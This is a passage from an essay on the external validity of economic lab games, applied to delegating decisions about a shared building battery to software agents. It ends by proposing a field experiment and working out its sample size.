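where *W* is the value of the money and *M* is the moral cost or benefit. The moral part depends on the stakes *v*, the social norms *n* and how closely others are watching, *s*. Participants in a laboratory know that a researcher is recording their choices, usually for small stakes, so morality should weigh more heavily there than in an anonymous market. Levitt and List also point to the context of the decision and to the kind of people who volunteer for experiments.

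The main example is List's research on sports card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers didn't know they were in an experiment. There, a higher offer got a better card only if the buyer could have the card's quality checked and might come back. Such effects can also fade with time. In another experiment, workers who received an unexpected gift worked harder for a few hours, but not over the following days.

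Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, reply that a card show is also just one particular setting. An outcome *Y*, such as a worker's effort, depends on many causes:

*Y* = *f*(*X*₁, *X*₂, …, *X*ₙ).

The effect of changing one variable generally depends on the values of all the others, whether researchers measure it in a laboratory or a market. Predicting the effect in another setting therefore requires a theory of which variables matter. Falk and Heckman add that people outside laboratories are often watched too, and that researchers can vary the stakes and the participants. In one experiment, people still repaid generosity when they could earn the equivalent of three months' income.

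This argument helps with delegation. If *X*₁ is simply whether a person delegates, its effect will be the same everywhere as long as it adds to the other causes without interacting with them:

*Y* = φ(*X*₁) + *g*(*X*₂, …, *X*ₙ).

Being watched might raise everyone's contributions. If it raised them equally with and without a delegate, the measured effect of delegating would still be correct. But Terrucha and colleagues found that the effect of delegating on a group's total contribution depended on whether players had three or five contribution levels (*p* = 0.003 in the first game and 0.022 in the second). If such a small change in the rules matters, we can't assume that the effect will be the same in a building.

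### Do the same people cooperate outside the game?

For *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) recruited 363 people in London, mostly current and former students. Participants played seven games, including a public goods game in which four people each had £10 and any money they put into the group fund was doubled. On another day, as they left the laboratory with £30 in cash, each received one of five requests from someone who seemed unconnected with the games.

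| Request | People | Agreed or gave something |
|---|---|---|
| Help carry two boxes | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research | 48 | 50% |

The researchers calculated 48 correlations between decisions in the games and responses to the requests, and only one was statistically significant. Chance alone would produce two or three. The games did slightly better at predicting how often people said they had helped others in the past, but no correlation reached 0.2.

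The experiment is stronger evidence against a strong general link than against a weak one. With 50 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so a true correlation of 0.14 would be detected only about one time in six.

That is roughly the size other studies have found. The published version, *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, added a meta-analysis of earlier research. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) report in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* that 39.7% of the correlations in that meta-analysis were significant and that the average was 0.14. A correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2% of the variation between people.

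Some of the more encouraging studies concern shared resources. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez list Fehr and Leibbrandt's study of fishers and the study by Rustagi and colleagues of Ethiopian forest groups among those that found significant correlations between behaviour in games and in real life. A game about a common fund may be more like managing a fishery than lending a phone. But Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez also warn that researchers more readily publish positive results, and that most studies compare just one game with one kind of behaviour, which makes a chance correlation more likely.

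Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested whether a game predicts a real decision better when it resembles that decision more closely. They had people divide about €5 in one or two of four versions of the dictator game. A few days later, the same people met someone collecting for a charity on their campus.

| Version of the game | Correlation with the later donation |
|---|---|
| Divide money from the researchers with another participant | 0.21 |
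| Divide it with a charity | about 0.18 |
| Earn the money first, then divide it with a charity | about 0.58 |
| Earn the money first, then meet a collector for the charity | 0.65 |

Having people earn the money made by far the biggest difference. The changes made the game a better guide to one kind of behaviour but not to generosity in general, since they didn't help predict who would later look up volunteering opportunities. The final version of the game was also very similar to the event it was supposed to predict.

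The delegation experiments mostly used money provided by the researchers. Participants may have spent it more freely than tenants would use heating they pay for. This would affect how much people contribute whether they delegate or decide for themselves, but it would change the measured effect of delegation only if people treat free money differently when they delegate.

Researchers can also build a game around a real public good. Goeschl and colleagues used a task in which participants' tokens are used to retire European emission permits, so contributing helps the climate instead of another player. However, participants still know they are in a study.

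### What the die-roll task predicts

The evidence is better for the die-roll task that Köbis and colleagues used to study dishonesty. They cite research in which cheating on die rolls predicted fare-dodging on public transport, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. The task therefore seems to reflect something about how people behave when honesty costs them money.

But in those studies people cheated in person. Köbis and colleagues assigned people to interfaces at random, and cheating was far more common with the goal dial, so most people who cheated with it would have been honest in person. The fact that the few who cheat in person also dodge fares is weak evidence about this much larger group. Researchers would have to compare interfaces in a real task, such as filing expense claims, to find out whether the dial has the same effect elsewhere.

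### Tests of a delegate may not carry over either

A company might want to check how considerate its delegate is before selling it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) examines whether such a check would work for the language models Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model took 15 short tests of how it weighs its own payoff, another player's payoff, inequality and the environment. It then played a public goods game, a collective-risk dilemma and a common-pool resource game, each with one scripted partner.

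Without instructions about what to value, all three models gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in the tests, but almost none in the games. A designer who relied on the tests would have expected much more considerate agents. Behaviour in one game was a better guide to behaviour in another than the tests were.

Abels and colleagues also told the models what to care about, as a principal might. When they told the models to care only about the environment, they estimated from the models' choices how much weight the models gave it, on a scale where 1 means that nothing else counts. The average was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the common-pool game. Part of the gap may come from the estimation, because a selfish player can also benefit from holding back in a common-pool game. Still, a tenant's battery has features of both games, so a delegate that follows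 such an instruction in one game could need separate testing in the other.

### Which conditions could change the effect of delegation

The collective-risk experiments shared several features that real delegation often lacks. Changing any of them could make delegation look better or worse.

The researchers decided who would use an agent, whereas tenants would usually decide for themselves. Levitt and List suggest that people who care strongly about others may avoid competitive markets and hire less scrupulous agents to deal in them on their behalf. If considerate tenants likewise left decisions about the battery to less scrupulous agents, delegation would reduce cooperation more than an experiment with compulsory agents would show. But in the die-roll task, cheating rates were similar whether delegation was compulsory or optional.

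Letting people choose whether to delegate also produces mixed groups. Suppose two of four players delegate and two play in person. In the last three rounds, the two people can make up a shortfall of 12 by each paying 4 a round instead of 2. Such a group should hit its target more often than a group of four fixed agents, but only the people who didn't delegate pay the extra.

**Revising the instructions.** Principals in the collective-risk experiments couldn't change anything during a game, while most real software lets users change its settings. Revision should help groups reach their target, since an inability to adjust seems to explain much of the variation in their results. It could also weaken any benefit of commitment, though the available evidence is reassuring. In the car experiments by de Melo and colleagues, people who programmed an agent cooperated more even when they could change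 their minds. Terrucha and colleagues also found that people who delegated were more likely than direct players to change their pattern of contributions between games (*p* = 0.013), so principals do revise their instructions, at least when a researcher presents them with the settings.

**Knowing the target.** Every participant knew exactly how much the group needed, whereas tenants don't know how cold the night will be. This uncertainty should make everyone less successful, but it should hurt people who play directly more than those who delegate, because the direct players' main advantage is being able to steer towards a known target.

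A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose all groups contribute 92 on average, with a standard deviation of 18 for delegating groups (as estimated earlier for the 2025 experiment) and 5 for direct ones. The target is either exactly 80 or varies around 80 with a standard deviation of 20, and nobody learns its value in time. If everything follows a normal distribution, the chance of success is

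Φ((92 − 80) / √(σ² + τ²)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the groups' totals and τ is that of the target.

| Type of group | Target known | Target uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating | 75% | 67% |
| Playing directly | 99% | 72% |

The gap shrinks from 24 percentage points to 5. The spreads are made up, except for the standard deviation for delegates. People might also contribute more or less when they are unsure of the target. Researchers have studied uncertain targets with people playing for themselves, but none of the delegation experiments varied how much players knew.

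All players started with the same endowment of 40 units, which made 20 an obvious fair share, but tenants have different flats, incomes and health. Suppose two players have 60 units and two have 20, with a target of 80. If they contribute in proportion to what they have, the richer players contribute 3 units a round and end with 30, while the poorer players contribute 1 and end with 10.

Suppose each player instead sends an agent that opens with this amount and then matches the others' average, rounded to the nearest whole unit. After the first round, the richer players' agents see contributions of 3, 1 and 1 and drop to 2, while the poorer players' agents see 3, 3 and 1 and rise to 2. All four then contribute 2 per round until the end. The group still collects exactly 80, but each richer player keeps 39 units and each poorer player keeps 1.

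Unequal endowments could do more to make delegation unfair than to make it fail, so a researcher who looked only at the success rate could miss the problem. Neither of the collective-risk experiments on delegation tested this.

Terrucha and colleagues used small groups of four, partly because online participants tend to drop out. Delegates should have more of an advantage in larger groups as long as their mistakes are independent, but members of larger groups also have less reason to think their own contribution will decide the result. No delegation experiment has varied group size on its own.

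Within each condition, everyone delegated using the same menu or rule table. In a real building, one tenant might fill in rules while another asks a language model to keep the bill low. Mixing kinds of agent should make it less likely that they all fail together, but an agent that reacts to its neighbours may misread those that work differently. The models that Abels and colleagues tested also differed in how closely they followed instructions. Across the games, the correlation between the priorities the researchers asked for and the priorities the researchers inferred was 0.92 for Gemma and 0.85 for Muse. No experiment with human principals has mixed different kinds of agent in a collective-risk dilemma.

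**Talk between agents.** The agents couldn't tell one another what they planned to do. If they could, four agents that were 12 units short could agree to contribute 3 each instead of reacting separately. Terrucha and colleagues note that communication, including pledges, has generally helped people in this game. The evidence for language-model agents is mixed. Messages helped agents that shared a computing allowance but didn't always help agents that booked patients at a clinic. So communication would probably raise the success rate for simple agents with a common target, though agents could also use it to bargain to contribute less.

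### The shared battery under these conditions

Suppose ten tenants share a battery in their building. They choose whether to delegate, can change their settings at any time and don't know how much charge the building will need overnight. Four predictions from the 2025 experiment would hold to different degrees in this case.

| Prediction | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Tenants leave more charge when they delegate | Doubtful |
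| The charge left overnight misses the target by more | Only with simple delegates |
| Some tenants give up much more than others | Probably |
| Tenants correct their settings after a failure instead of giving up | Possibly, if they can see what went wrong |

A thermostat or charger allows fine adjustments, so it more closely matches the condition with five contribution levels, where delegation didn't raise contributions. Even that result came from a game in which people knew the target and started with equal amounts.

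Battery software can easily read the time and the remaining charge, so it needn't miss the target the way the experiment's agents did. If a building used simpler rules, its failures would follow a different pattern from those in the experiment, because fixed rules give similar results on similar nights. One building might run short night after night while another always had charge to spare. Tenants in the first building would at least have a clear reason to change their settings.

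Greater inequality is the most robust of the four predictions. Delegating groups shared the cost less equally in both games and with both three and five contribution levels. Differences in tenants' needs would probably widen these gaps, as in the example with unequal endowments. A delegate could reduce the gaps if it had information about each tenant's needs, but tenants may not want to share it.

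The recovery after failure is harder to carry over. Principals in the experiment saw how the other agents were programmed, but tenants who wake up to a cold flat may see only that the battery is empty. If they can't tell a badly set delegate from a greedy neighbour, they might contribute less afterwards, much as the direct players did when their groups failed. A building could test this cheaply by showing every tenant a summary of the delegates' rules.

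All the principals in the 2025 experiment wrote rules, so it is still unknown whether tenants who state only a goal would take more from their neighbours.

### A field experiment with shared batteries

An electricity company could test these predictions in apartment buildings during one winter. It would give every tenant the same app, showing the battery's charge, the weather forecast and the building's total use, and then randomly assign whole buildings to one of three arrangements:

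- tenants decide by hand each evening how much power to draw
- a delegate follows rules that the tenant has written, including what to do when the reserve is low
- a delegate pursues a goal that the tenant has set between comfort and cost.

All the tenants would have the same information, so comparing written rules with manual control would isolate the effect of delegation. Comparing the two kinds of delegate would show whether having to write a rule about the reserve makes people more considerate. The company would have to assign whole buildings rather than individual flats to each condition, because one tenant's delegate affects everyone who shares the battery.

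Each building would stay in one arrangement, even though having it try all three in turn might cost less, because the effects of one arrangement could carry over to the next. Elmalech and colleagues found that writing an agent changed how students played afterwards, so tenants who had written rules might go on thinking about the reserve after returning to manual control.

The experiment could start with four weeks of manual control everywhere, followed by twelve weeks of the assigned arrangement. The main outcome would be the share of nights in the last four weeks on which the battery lasted until morning. By then, some of the novelty of the app and of being in a study should have worn off. The company should also record:

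- how far the remaining charge was from what the building needed
- how the tenants divided the power, compared with their needs
- indoor temperatures and bills
- how often tenants changed their settings or overruled their delegates.

Every flat would need a guaranteed minimum of heating, so that nobody gets dangerously cold because of a neighbour's instructions. Tenants should also be free to switch their delegate off. The main analysis would still count tenants who do so under the arrangement the company had assigned to their building, because leaving them out could make delegation look better than it was.

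For a rough sample size, suppose the battery lasts on 70% of nights under manual control and the researchers want to detect a change of 10 percentage points. Buildings' success rates over four weeks might have a standard deviation of about 17 points, partly from lasting differences between buildings and partly from luck. With an 80% chance of detecting the change, and a stricter significance threshold of 0.025 to allow for two comparisons, each arrangement needs

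2 × (2.24 + 0.84)² × 17.3² / 10² ≈ 57 buildings.

The four weeks of manual control at the start would reduce this number. If a building's early success rate correlates at 0.6 with its later one, adjusting for it cuts the requirement by 36%, to 37 buildings. Allowing for one in ten to drop out raises that to about 41, or 123 in all. With ten flats each, that is about 1,200 households. The standard deviation and the correlation are guesses, so a pilot should measure them first.

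A much smaller trial, with about ten buildings per arrangement, could detect an effect of delegation as large as in the 2025 experiment, even without the early measurements. The overall success rates of delegating and direct groups there differed by 25 percentage points. But battery software could avoid many of the mistakes agents made in that experiment, so planning for such a large effect would be unwise.

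Few companies manage 120 buildings with shared batteries. A company that doesn't could put its customers into random groups of ten and offer each group a discount on evenings when its combined use stayed below a limit. The limit could vary with the weather, and customers would still be giving up real heat. But they wouldn't know the other members of their group, so the results might apply less well to neighbours who know each other.

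Before the winter, the researchers could also have the tenants play a collective-risk dilemma, both in person and through an agent. They could then check whether the tenants who contributed most in the game also left the most charge in the battery, and whether delegation had a similar effect on game contributions and battery use. If the game results predicted which tenants were generous but not the effect of delegation, a company could use the game to study its customers but not to choose their software.
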